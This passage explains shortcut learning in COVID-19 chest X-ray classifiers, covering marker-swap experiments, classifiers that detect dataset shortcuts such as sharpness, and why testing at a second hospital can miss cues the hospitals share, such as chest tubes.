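They also edited individual images, as in the experiments with planted cues. They swapped the left–right markers between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. The marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the models used how patients were positioned.

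Better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one image property, such as sharpness. If such a classifier can separate a dataset's positive cases from its negative ones, that property is a possible shortcut. The classifiers detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Each classifier covers only the property it was trained to detect.

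Testing a model at another hospital can miss shortcuts that exist at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets, so shortcuts may also explain some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data. They conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the models' performance, but they did not measure how much of the half that remained came from these shared cues.

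Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that no external test of this kind would expose. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" often show one. A network that relied on the tube could do well at every hospital that uses this treatment, yet miss collapsed lungs in untreated emergency patients.
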